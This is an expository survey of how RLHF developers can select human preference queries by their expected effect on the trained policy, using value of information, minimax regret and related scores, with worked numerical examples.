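# Choosing human feedback by its expected effect on the trained policy

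## How human labels shape a policy, and why some labels change nothing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when they can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot write a formula for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, which turns a text-predicting model into a useful product.

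Every label takes a person's time, so developers can label only a small fraction of the responses their systems generate and must choose which ones. Most rules for choosing aim to make the reward model accurate. Others aim for labels that are likely to improve the system trained on the reward model. The two approaches can lead developers to ask labellers quite different questions.

### The feedback loop

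A policy is the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions or responses. A reward model is a model, fitted to human labels, that scores behaviour. A query is one question put to a person, such as which of two responses is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, connected these parts in a loop and applied it to video games and simulated robots. Three processes run side by side:

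1. The policy acts in its environment, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A selection rule picks pairs of short clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person, who prefers one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A fitting procedure updates the reward model to match all the comparisons collected so far, and the updated model guides the next round of policy training.

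The third process needs a link between scores and choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the total scores of clips $A$ and $B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises a clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of four points raises it to 98%. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each label carries a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the chosen clip. The penalty is 0.31 for a label that agrees with a 73% prediction and 1.31 for one that contradicts it. Because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, Christiano and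 colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random reply, which caps any prediction at 95%.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 points to every score would leave its predictions unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that pairwise labels can therefore reveal only differences in reward. They also describe a common safeguard in language model training, which is to penalize the policy for moving too far from the starting model. Without this penalty, the policy may drift towards responses that the reward model scores too highly.

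The timing of labels also matters. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start of training, the policy later moved into situations that the labels did not cover. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and played extremely long volleys.

In the same experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. Each robot task used 700 human labels and each Atari game 5,500, and the human time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. For an Atari game, computing cost about $25 and 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage cost about $36, so human time was already the larger expense, even for judgements that required no expertise.

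### Return, regret and the posterior

The return of a policy is the total reward that it collects on average. It depends on how often the policy visits each state (each situation the system can be in) and on the reward there:

$$G(\pi) = \sum_s f_\pi(s)\, r(s)$$

Here $r(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, and $f_\pi(s)$ is the visitation frequency, the average number of times policy $\pi$ visits that state. Many systems discount later visits, so they count for less. Human labels give information only about $r$. Where the system is easy to run, developers can estimate $f_\pi$ without labels by letting the policy act and counting its visits.

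For two policies, subtraction gives

$$G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2) = \sum_s \left[f_{\pi_1}(s) - f_{\pi_2}(s)\right] r(s)$$

If both policies visit a state equally often, the bracket is zero and the state's reward doesn't affect the comparison. This is the main reason a perfectly informative label may not help choose a policy.

Regret is the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the policy obtained, both calculated under the true reward. A reward model can have large errors and still lead to zero regret, as long as it still ranks the best policy highest.

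The true reward function is unknown, so some methods keep a posterior, which assigns a probability to each possible reward function given the labels collected so far. Each reward function implies a return for every policy, so the posterior also determines how likely each policy is to be the best. A label can reduce uncertainty about the reward function without changing these policy probabilities.

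### Four foods and two useful ratings

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot is on a small grid that holds a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. It has four moves and cannot pass through walls, and more food is always better than less. It does not know which foods the person likes, but it can ask for a rating of each.

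A rule designed to learn the whole reward function would select all four foods for rating. But the layout leaves only two policies that could be best. Both collect the cherry and skip the pear, so ratings of the apple and the corn are enough to choose between them.

Suppose the first policy takes the cherry and the apple, the second takes the cherry and the corn, and there is no discounting. The cherry's value then cancels out when the two returns are compared. With invented values of 3 for the cherry, 5 for the apple and 2 for the corn, the returns are 8 and 5, so choosing the second policy would mean a regret of 3. If the cherry is worth 30 instead, the returns are 35 and 32, and the regret is still 3. The pear contributes nothing to either return because neither policy visits it.

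The example assumes that liking one food is unrelated to liking another. If people who like cherries also tend to like apples, a rating of the cherry is indirect evidence about the apple and may well help to choose the route. A question's usefulness depends on whether its answer changes the estimated difference between policies that could still be best, and a question about one state can do this by changing the estimate for another.

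Labels can also be useful for states that a good policy never visits. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) searched for the best sets of states to label in several small simulated environments. The best sets included states on high-return paths, but also traps and other harmful states, even when there were very few labels. Labelling a trap keeps the policy out because the training method filled in a default value such as zero for missing rewards, so an unlabelled trap could look harmless and attract the policy. The pear is different because no policy that could be best goes there, with or without a rating.

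The same experiments show how much the placement of labels can matter. In an environment with a cliff edge, Chaudhari and colleagues labelled 30% of the states. Labelling states that the latest policy tended to visit led to an average return of −93, close to the −84 achieved by the best selection they found, while labelling states at random led to −1,275. In an environment of two rooms with a rarely visited passage between them, random placement did better. With half the states labelled, it achieved 0.7, compared with 0.2 for following the latest policy. How often the current policy visits a state is therefore a poor guide to how a label there would affect the policy.

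### From disagreement to value of information

Putting the policy first predates the gridworld. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) trained simulated agents by asking an expert to rank demonstrations. They valued an accurate model of the expert's preferences only as a means to a competent policy. A couple of dozen rankings were enough on their two test problems.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies an agent that must pay a fee each time it sees a reward. The agent aims to maximise total reward minus total fees, so learning about the reward function is useful only if it helps the agent earn more reward. Krueger and colleagues note that every game of chess begins from the same board, so no player can gain by knowing what that board is worth. They also built an environment shaped like a long Y, in which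 every state is unavoidable except the two at the far end. An ideal agent would pay to learn about those two states only.

Christiano and colleagues cited both works in 2017 but used a simpler rule. They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they intended to show the human, had each model predict the human's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The reasoning is that predictions differ where the existing labels don't yet determine the answer.

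They called this rule "a crude approximation" and reported that in some tasks it "actually impairs performance". Ideally, they wrote, one would choose queries by their expected value of information (EVOI), which is the expected gain in return from choosing the policy after seeing the answer rather than before. They left that to future work.

The disagreement rule does not account for whether a label would change the policy. In the gridworld, three reward models with no labels for the cherry or the apple may disagree equally about both, even though only the apple affects the choice of route. The pear is less likely to use up queries, because the candidate clips come from the policy's own behaviour and the robot seldom goes near the pear. A developer who drew candidates from a wider pool would lose that protection.

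Researchers still usually choose queries to make the reward model more accurate. Liu and colleagues describe selecting queries as a way to improve the estimated reward model's accuracy within a limited annotation budget. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) likewise aims to use fewer queries while maintaining the reward model's quality. These criteria are accuracy-focused, whereas a policy-focused criterion picks queries by their expected effect on the policy or its return.

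### How far accuracy carries over to the policy

Experiments with language models suggest that a more accurate reward model often does not produce a better policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks in the right order. This measure ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and yet give nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to produce, which leaves almost no signal for training.

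Razin and colleagues deliberately built such a model, using a strong existing reward model to stand in for the human. The model they built was 100% accurate but improved the policy more slowly than ordinary reward models that ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. But over longer runs, the gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could reverse as the policy began to exploit their errors.

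*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models that nobody had designed to fail. Across 17 of them, low scores on an accuracy benchmark roughly predicted poor policies. However, compatible models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. How the reward model is used also matters. When a system generated 16 responses and kept the one the reward model scored highest, benchmark accuracy predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models.

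None of these studies compared ways of choosing queries, so they cannot show that a policy-focused criterion would have done better. But they undermine the assumption that a label is worth collecting whenever it makes the reward model more accurate. Lindner and colleagues provide more direct evidence from simulated robots. Their method, which is designed to gather information about which policy is best, found significantly better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward model overall.

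### What happens to the pear

The robot in the gridworld can reach zero regret without any information about the pear. Its reward model may be badly wrong about the pear, but the error is behaviour-neutral, meaning that correcting it would not change the current policy. An error about the cherry is also behaviour-neutral, but the person has a chance to react to the cherry because the robot brings one back on every trip, while the pear stays out of sight.

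The error is harmless only under the conditions of the example. If someone removes a wall or allows the robot a fifth move, a route to the pear may become one of the policies that could be best, and the reward model's estimate for the pear will still be its initial guess. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a method designed to find a good policy in a single environment may not be the best way to learn a reward model for others. A policy-focused criterion leaves the pear unrated because it gives that rating no value. This leaves open whether the pear should be rated anyway, and who, if anyone, should look for such errors before the conditions change.

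## Calculating what one label is worth

A rating of the pear has no value to the food-collecting robot because no answer would change its route. The expected value of information (EVOI) turns this kind of judgement into a number that a developer can compare with the cost of asking. The calculation needs a posterior over reward functions, the return of each policy under each reward function, and the probability of each answer if a given reward function were the true one. It has four steps:

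1. Average each policy's return over the posterior and take the highest average. This is the best expected return available now.
2. For each possible answer, use Bayes' rule to work out what the posterior would be after hearing it.
3. For each of these posteriors, find the best policy and its expected return.
4. Average the returns from step 3, weighting each by the probability of its answer, and subtract the figure from step 1.

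For a query $q$ with possible answers $y$, this gives

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)\mid y] \;-\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)]$$

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same definition for recommender systems, where the choice is which item to recommend. The subtracted term is the same for every query, so a developer can leave it out when ranking queries, but it matters for deciding whether to ask any.

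### Two policies and three questions

Suppose policy A returns 10 if reward hypothesis H1 is true and 0 if H2 is true, while policy B returns 5 either way. H1 has a posterior probability of 0.6, so A's expected return is 6 and A is the better choice now.

A perfectly reliable answer would reveal which hypothesis is true. With probability 0.6 the answer is H1, and the developer keeps A and gets 10. With probability 0.4 it is H2, and the developer switches to B and gets 5. The average is 8, compared with 6 for choosing A without the answer, so the answer is worth 2.0. This is the expected value of perfect information, the most that any answer about these hypotheses can be worth. It equals the expected regret of choosing A now, since A has no regret under H1 and a regret of 5 under H2.

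Real labels are less reliable, and the corresponding figure for an imperfect observation is the expected value of sample information. If the answer is right 80% of the time under either hypothesis, the calculation runs as follows:

| Answer | Probability of answer | Probability of H1 afterwards | Expected return of A | Expected return of B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 8.57 | 5 | A |
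| H2 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 2.73 | 5 | B |

The weighted average of the best returns is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 5 = 7.0, so the answer is worth 1.0. Reducing the error rate from 20% to zero would double its value. At 60% accuracy the value falls to zero, because an answer of H2 would only make A and B equally good. The answer would still give some information about the reward, but not enough to justify a switch.

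Both policies might also collect a shared reward that is equally likely to be +2 or −2, regardless of whether H1 or H2 is true. Learning its value yields 1 bit of information, while learning which hypothesis is true yields 0.97 bits. The expected returns of A and B become 8 and 7 if the shared reward is +2, and 4 and 3 if it is −2. A is ahead in both cases and its average return is still 6, so learning the shared reward is worth nothing. A developer who chose questions by how many bits they yield about the whole reward function would still ask about the shared reward first.

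### From sampling problems to personal preferences

The idea is much older than machine learning. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces early versions to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson. Both wanted to explain why people should prefer to act on more evidence. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000; first published in 1961), developed techniques for applying utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling. Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), asked what a construction company should pay to learn the lowest competing bid for a contract. A company that knew this bid could bid just below it, or stay out if that price would not cover its costs. It should pay no more than the amount by which knowing the bid raises its expected profit.

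In these problems the decision-maker knows what they want and is unsure about the world. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied the calculation to uncertainty about what a person wants, which a developer buying preference labels also faces. Its example was prenatal testing, which can detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but increases the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how a woman values the possible outcomes. The model had 108 outcomes, too many to ask about one by one.

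The system began with a probability distribution over women's preferences, estimated from earlier interviews. In each question, a woman chose between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Her choice showed whether she valued the certain outcome above or below a threshold set by the gamble's odds. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, if her values for different outcomes are unrelated, the most valuable threshold for an outcome always lies at a point where two testing strategies are equally good. A threshold elsewhere would separate women who should receive the same recommendation.

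They tested the method on the recorded preferences of 51 pregnant women. With a loose stopping threshold, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. The average loss compared with each woman's ideal strategy was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter threshold required 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the average loss to between 0.001 and 0.015. Some recommendations were much worse than average, with losses as high as 0.28 with the loose threshold and 0.087 with the strict one.

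Chajewska and colleagues used a myopic calculation, which values each question as if it were the last, because considering every possible sequence of later questions was intractable. One-step calculations are still used. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking the user a question with acting at once and letting the user correct the result, which can have information value of its own.

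### Why a free answer cannot have negative value

Let $\pi_0$ be the best policy now. After any answer the developer can still keep $\pi_0$, so the best return after that answer is at least as high as the return of $\pi_0$. Averaging over the answers gives

$$\sum_y p(y)\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)\mid y] \;\ge\; \sum_y p(y)\,\mathbb{E}[G(\pi_0)\mid y] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[G(\pi_0)]$$

The equality holds because the possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, average to the current one. The right-hand side is the best expected return available now, so EVOI cannot be negative. It is zero exactly when the same policy would be best, or tied for best, after every possible answer. Otherwise, EVOI is the probability that the answer leads to a switch, multiplied by the average gain from switching. In the 80% example, this is 0.44 × (5 − 2.73) = 1.0.

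Philosophers often credit this result to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out its assumptions. The answer must be free, and asking must not change the thing in question. Skyrms's example of a check that does change it comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The decision-maker must also be certain to update correctly and then choose the best option.

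Policy training may not meet this last condition. Training can produce a worse policy than the one it started from, even when the new label is correct. If the developer deploys the new policy without comparing it with the old one, the label has reduced the return.

### What goes wrong when beliefs are wrong

The proof concerns the developer's expected return, so the actual return can fall if the developer's expectations are wrong. In the A and B example, suppose the developer believes that the answers are right 80% of the time, but the labeller is guessing. The developer will then choose A after half of the answers and B after the other half, for an average return of 5.5, which is a loss of 0.5 instead of the calculated gain of 1.0.

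Too much confidence in a hypothesis makes useful questions look worthless. If the developer gives H1 a probability of 0.95 when the evidence supports only 0.6, an answer of H2 from an 80% reliable labeller lowers that probability only to 0.83. The developer would still choose A, so the calculated value of the label is zero instead of 1.0.

Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, examines people who systematically misread evidence. In one example, a person can take a safe option that pays 0 or a gamble that pays 20 in a good state and loses 30 in a bad one. The gamble is worth taking only if the good state is more than 60% likely. The person starts at 50%, and a favourable signal should raise this to about 56%. Someone who overreacts and raises it to 62.5% takes the gamble, with an expected loss of about 1.9. Without the signal, they would have taken the safe option and lost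 nothing.

Underreaction is less dangerous. People who move too little from their starting beliefs are never worse off with some information than with none, though they can do worse with a detailed signal than with a cruder one. In Whitmeyer's example, a person who moves only half as far as they should earns an average of 5 from a signal with two possible values and about 4.6 from a more informative signal with three. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort the correct posterior in the same way regardless of where the evidence came from, only Bayes' rule ensures that better information never hurts and sometimes helps.

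The decision-maker cannot detect this damage on their own, because under their distorted beliefs, having information always looks at least as good as having none. A developer with a faulty model of the labellers will therefore not get a negative EVOI as a warning, and needs an outside check, such as comparing the labels with known answers.

### Paying to see a reward

In a sequential task, one reward can affect the return of many policies. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) extends the proof to this setting by using the expected future return of each action. Krueger and colleagues needed to calculate the value of observing each reward. Their agent receives every reward but incurs a penalty for each one it chooses to observe.

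To price one reward, they compared two agents. The ignorant agent plans with its current beliefs, while the informed agent also knows that one reward exactly. The estimated value of information (VOI) is the expected difference in return between their policies:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[V_M(\pi_{\text{inf}}) - V_M(\pi_{\text{ign}})\right]$$

Here $M$ is a possible environment drawn from the agent's beliefs, and $V_M(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in it. Krueger and colleagues call the estimate greedy because it assumes the agent will gather no further information.

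The estimate also assumes perfect information, whereas the agent receives a single noisy observation. Dearden, Friedman and Andre, in *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (2013; first presented in 1999), had used a similar shortcut to guide exploration. They reasoned that learning an action's true value helps only if it shows that another action is better than the current favourite, or that the favourite is worse than the runner-up. Perfect information gives an upper limit on the one-step value of trying the action. Overestimating this value can help because a single noisy observation rarely changes which action looks best, so an agent that values observations one at a time may stop too early, even when several together would be worth requesting.

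Krueger and colleagues converted the estimate into a number of observations, $N = k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}/c$, where $E$ is the number of episodes left, $c$ is the fee for each observation and $k$ is a constant that sets how readily the agent pays it. With a VOI of 2, 100 episodes left, a fee of 10 and $k = 1$, the agent would observe the reward 20 times. The same reward justifies more observations early on because the agent has longer to benefit from what it learns.

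This method assigns zero value to labels on unavoidable states, which every policy visits equally often, because the agent treats the rewards of different states as unrelated. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, show how the position of a choice determines which states are worth querying. In their Late Fork environment, a series of forced moves leads to one choice at the end, and only the rewards at that choice are worth querying. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and forced moves follow on each branch. The agent should query all the rewards along both branches because they help determine which branch is better.

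Krueger and colleagues tested their methods in small simulated environments over 4,096 episodes, with query fees of 1 and 10. The value-of-information methods did better in the long Y, where most states are unavoidable. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, they earned higher returns than the alternatives but did worse overall once query fees were subtracted. The methods that did better there simulated several querying schedules in advance and chose the best. Results were similar in a four-by-four grid. When the fee was high, never querying did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues warned against treating the experiments as a rigorous evaluation. The results support the value-of-information methods mainly where many rewards don't affect the choice.

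Common exploration methods offer little help with this problem. One method plans as if uncertain rewards were high, and another, Thompson sampling, plans for one environment drawn at random from the agent's beliefs. Schulze and Evans point out that both treat the imagined environment as known, so the agent has no reason to accept a penalty for observing its rewards. Their own method simulates future decisions, including what the agent would do after such an observation. An earlier version requested observations far too rarely because its simulated agents did not use what they had learned. The corrected version was close to optimal in small problems and outperformed simpler rules in larger ones, though Schulze and Evans also found obstacles to scaling it up.

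### The cost of an exact calculation

The third step of the EVOI calculation takes the most computation because it requires finding the best policy for every possible answer. If only the rewards are uncertain, the best policy for each answer is the one that does best under the average reward function, because returns are weighted sums of rewards. A developer therefore needs one training run per answer, rather than one for each reward function that remains possible. But choosing one comparison to label from 1,000, each with two possible answers, would still take 2,000 training runs. Each new label changes the posterior, so the calculation must then be repeated.

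Planning all future queries exactly is even harder. Krueger and colleagues consider an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options with yes-or-no rewards. The number of belief states grows roughly as $n^{2K}$ for $K$ options and $n$ rounds. For the six options and 10,000 rounds in one of their experiments, this is about $10^{48}$.

Chajewska and colleagues could do a one-step calculation because their medical decision tree was small. As the value of one outcome varied, the number of strategies that could be best never exceeded the number of nodes in the tree. In a recommender system, finding the best item after an answer requires no training, only a search for the highest average score, but a catalogue of 10,000 items contains about 50 million possible pairs to ask about. Vendrov and colleagues avoid checking them all by adjusting the features of hypothetical items to increase EVOI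 and then substituting the nearest real items.

Skipping the third step does not work. If a developer reuses the current returns for every answer and weights them by the answers' probabilities, the A and B example gives 0.56 × 6 + 0.44 × 6 = 6, so the question appears worthless. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a similar shortcut for agents that buy advice and found it no better than never asking.

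A more useful approximation is to train policies in advance. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, trained a robot on many possible tasks before it asked any questions. For each possible question, the robot estimated how each answer would change the probabilities of those tasks and averaged the action values it had already learned, so it did not need to train a new policy for each answer.

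These averages are too optimistic when tasks require different actions later, because they assume the robot will know by then which task it faces. They are also too pessimistic, because they assume the robot will ask no more questions. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors partly cancel, because another question would be most valuable when the tasks require different actions. In a driving simulation, their method scored higher with fewer questions than either random querying or a rule based on uncertainty. This result supports the approximation for short-term driving choices, but the method depends on the right task being among those the robot trained on.

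## Scoring questions by how much the policy would improve or change

Calculating EVOI exactly takes a lot of computation and requires a full posterior, so researchers have devised other scores that still rate a question by its effect on policies. Some are based on the worst case instead of probabilities. Others use probabilities but compare only a few policies, or measure how much the policy would change instead of how much it would improve.

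### Guarding against the worst loss

Suppose a developer knows only that each reward lies within some range. The feasible reward set $\mathcal{R}$ contains every reward function that fits these ranges and the answers so far. A policy's maximum regret is its regret under the feasible reward function that is least favourable to it. Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve:

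$$\text{MMR}(\mathcal{R}) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\,\max_{\pi'}\,\left[G_r(\pi') - G_r(\pi)\right]$$

Here $G_r(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ if $r$ is the true reward function. The formula describes a game in which the developer picks $\pi$, and an imaginary adversary then picks the reward function and a rival policy $\pi'$ to maximize the loss.

In the earlier example, policy A returned 10 under H1 and 0 under H2, while policy B returned 5 under both. Each has a maximum regret of 5, A's if H2 is true and B's if H1 is true. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives an average regret of 2.5 under either hypothesis, and no policy can guarantee less. This calculation doesn't use the probability of H1.

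Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, used minimax regret to choose questions in sequential tasks. Each question asks whether the reward for taking one action in one state is above the midpoint of its remaining range, so either answer halves the range. Their "current solution" rule picks the state $s$ and action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\max\{f(s,a),\, g(s,a)\}\;\Delta(s,a)$$

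where $\Delta$ is the width of the range, $f$ is how often the minimax-regret policy takes that action in that state, and $g$ is the same frequency for the adversary's policy. A range 10 points wide scores only 1 if neither policy uses that reward more than 0.1 times. A range 2 points wide scores 6 if one of them uses it three times. A simpler rule, which always halves the largest gap, would ask about the 10-point range first.

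Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules on 20 randomly generated problems with ten states and five actions each, which makes 50 unknown rewards per problem. Under the current-solution rule, minimax regret reached zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, while the reward ranges shrank only to 67.8% of their original total width. Halving the largest gap shrank them to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. Zero minimax regret means the policy is optimal for every reward function still in the feasible set, so the current-solution rule produced a provably optimal policy with about two-thirds of the original uncertainty about rewards remaining. Most state-action pairs received no questions, and a few received as many as eight. A near-optimal policy was available after fewer than 50 questions, and the later questions mainly proved that it was good.

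A second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. Finding a single reward in such a system can require intensive simulation, so it helps to ask few questions even though no person answers them. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs on average. When Regan and Boutilier instead built the questions around the policy with the best worst-case return, the questions covered 68%.

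The current-solution rule would skip the pear in the food-collecting example, because neither policy goes to it. But it could waste questions on the cherry, which both policies collect, whenever the cherry had the widest range. Weighting each range by the difference between $f$ and $g$ would prevent this.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing time. Finding the adversary's exact best choice requires a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, and computing time grew faster than the number of states. A simplified version kept the average error below 10% in small problems and took under three seconds per calculation in the server task. All the tests assumed error-free answers.

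### Listing the policies that could be best

The adversary only needs to consider candidate policies, meaning those that are optimal for at least one feasible reward function. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, list these policies in advance. For each one, they then calculate the largest lead it could have over the developer's policy:

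$$\text{PMR}(\pi, \pi') = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\,\left[G_r(\pi') - G_r(\pi)\right]$$

The largest of these leads is the maximum regret of $\pi$. On small random problems, once the list was ready, this method took roughly a tenth as long as their earlier exact method.

The length of the list of candidate policies depends mainly on how many parameters the reward function has. In problems with 64 states, increasing the number of parameters from two to eight raised the average number of candidate policies from 2 to 6,116, and the time to find them from about one second to 22 hours. With a simple reward function, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average only from about 3 to 11. A complete list is therefore realistic for a reward function with a handful of parameters, but not for a large neural network.

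In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier remove some candidate policies from the list as answers rule out reward functions, and use the computing time saved to add others. Their method also bounds the regret added by an incomplete list. If a missing policy can beat the best listed one by at most $\varepsilon$ under any feasible reward function, the chosen policy's maximum regret is at most $2\varepsilon$ above the minimum. In their tests, a list of 500 policies brought $\varepsilon$ below 1% of its starting value.

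### Showing a person two good policies

Instead of asking about individual rewards, a developer can show a person the behaviour of two policies and ask which is better. Akrour and colleagues compare each new policy $\pi$ with the best one so far, $\pi^*$. They choose the new policy by its expected utility of selection:

$$\text{EUS}(\pi, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{G(\pi),\, G(\pi^*)\}\right]$$

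The average is over the reward functions that fit the person's previous rankings. Suppose the current best policy is certain to return 6. A new policy that returns 16 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise has an expected return of only 3.2, but the pair scores 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 6 = 8. A safer new policy that is equally likely to return 6.5 or 5.5 gives a score of 6.25. The riskier policy gives a higher score because the person can reject it if it turns out badly.

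Akrour and colleagues could not calculate this average exactly for policies with many behavioural features, so they replaced it with two representative reward functions, one fitted as if the new policy had won and the other as if it had lost. This made the method practical but gave up the guarantees that come with the exact score. On simulated car-driving and cancer-dosing tasks, the method needed about 15 demonstrations to match one that started with an expert's demonstration.

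The score also ignores the possibility that, after hearing the person's choice, the developer may do best with a third policy outside the pair. EVOI accounts for this by searching all the policies after every answer. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010), Viappiani and Boutilier showed that a developer can find the best question without this search. They distinguished between a recommendation set, from which a person takes a favourite, and a query set, which a system shows to learn about the person. Under broad conditions, the best recommendation set of a given size is also the best query set.

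Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, prove that no question is worth more than asking the person to choose from the best recommendation set. For any question, the policies the developer would choose after each possible answer can themselves be offered to the person as a recommendation set. A person who chooses from this set without error does at least as well as the developer, who had to choose on the basis of one answer, so the set is worth at least as much as the original question. Any recommendation set is also worth at least as much when used as a question, because the developer can always give the person the option they picked.

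Their example has four laptops and two equally likely kinds of buyer, video editors who care only about speed and travellers who care only about battery life. One laptop is worth 1 to editors and 0.05 to travellers, and another is worth the reverse. The other two are compromises, one worth 0.6 to editors and 0.5 to travellers and the other worth the reverse. The compromises have the highest expected value individually, 0.55 each, but offering both gives an average of only 0.6. Offering the two extreme laptops gives 1, and the choice reveals which kind of buyer is choosing. Every other pair reveals this too, so a pair can be a good question without being a good recommendation.

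With 1,000 policies, a developer can score about 500,000 pairs without searching all 1,000 policies again after each possible answer. If answers are error-free, choosing the best single policy and then the best partner for it guarantees at least 75% of the value of the best pair.

The result also holds if people choose each worse option with a small fixed probability, as long as the developer may use a smaller set. Under the Bradley-Terry model, where mistakes are more common when options are close, it holds only approximately. Asking about the best recommendation pair is then worth at most 0.28 points less than asking the best question, on that model's scale. A person comparing two options 0.28 points apart would choose the better one only 57% of the time. The loss can still be large relative to the value of the best question. In one example with very noisy answers, the best question was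 worth 0.020 and the best recommendation pair only 0.005.

Viappiani and Boutilier proved a matching result for minimax regret with error-free answers. In an example with five products, the question chosen by the current-solution approach reduced worst-case regret from 0.5 to 0.1, while the best pair reduced it to 0.07.

These results assume that people can judge each option as a whole. Someone comparing two short clips does not see either policy's average return, so the equivalence gives less support to choosing clips this way.

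### Asking where a mistake would cost most

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, start from possible reward functions and look for two that would be costly to confuse. If $\pi_1$ is the best policy for reward function $r_1$, and $\pi_2$ is the best for $r_2$, the score is

$$p(r_1)\,p(r_2)\,\left[\text{regret of } \pi_2 \text{ under } r_1 + \text{regret of } \pi_1 \text{ under } r_2\right]$$

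The person then compares $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$. A high score means that both reward functions fit the earlier answers reasonably well and that acting on the wrong one would give a much worse result. The probabilities $p(r_1)$ and $p(r_2)$ allow for wrong answers and reduce the weight of unlikely reward functions, so maximum regret is not a pure worst-case score despite its name. Wilde and colleagues work with robot paths and measure regret relative to the cost or reward of the best path.

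They compared the maximum-regret score with one that aims to reduce uncertainty about the reward parameters, using simulated users who answered ten questions. In a driving task with four features, the two did about equally well, although the uncertainty-based score gave more accurate parameters. In a harder version with more features, the maximum-regret score brought the average loss close to zero by the eighth question. The uncertainty-based score improved little after the sixth, and its worst quarter of runs still had losses of up to about 20%. The difference was largest in a navigation task with 19 unknown weights, where the maximum-regret score found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions, even though its parameter estimates were just as poor as the other method's.

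The questions were also easier to answer because they showed paths whose costs differed greatly. In the first driving task, simulated users had an average 94% chance of choosing correctly, compared with 84% for the uncertainty-based questions. Wilde and colleagues did not test the method on real people.

In the driving task, a reward estimate that produced a good path in one traffic situation usually did so in others, with a correlation of 0.92. In the navigation task, there was no correlation between routes. Each weight described a particular area, so learning enough for one route gave little information about areas that only other routes crossed.

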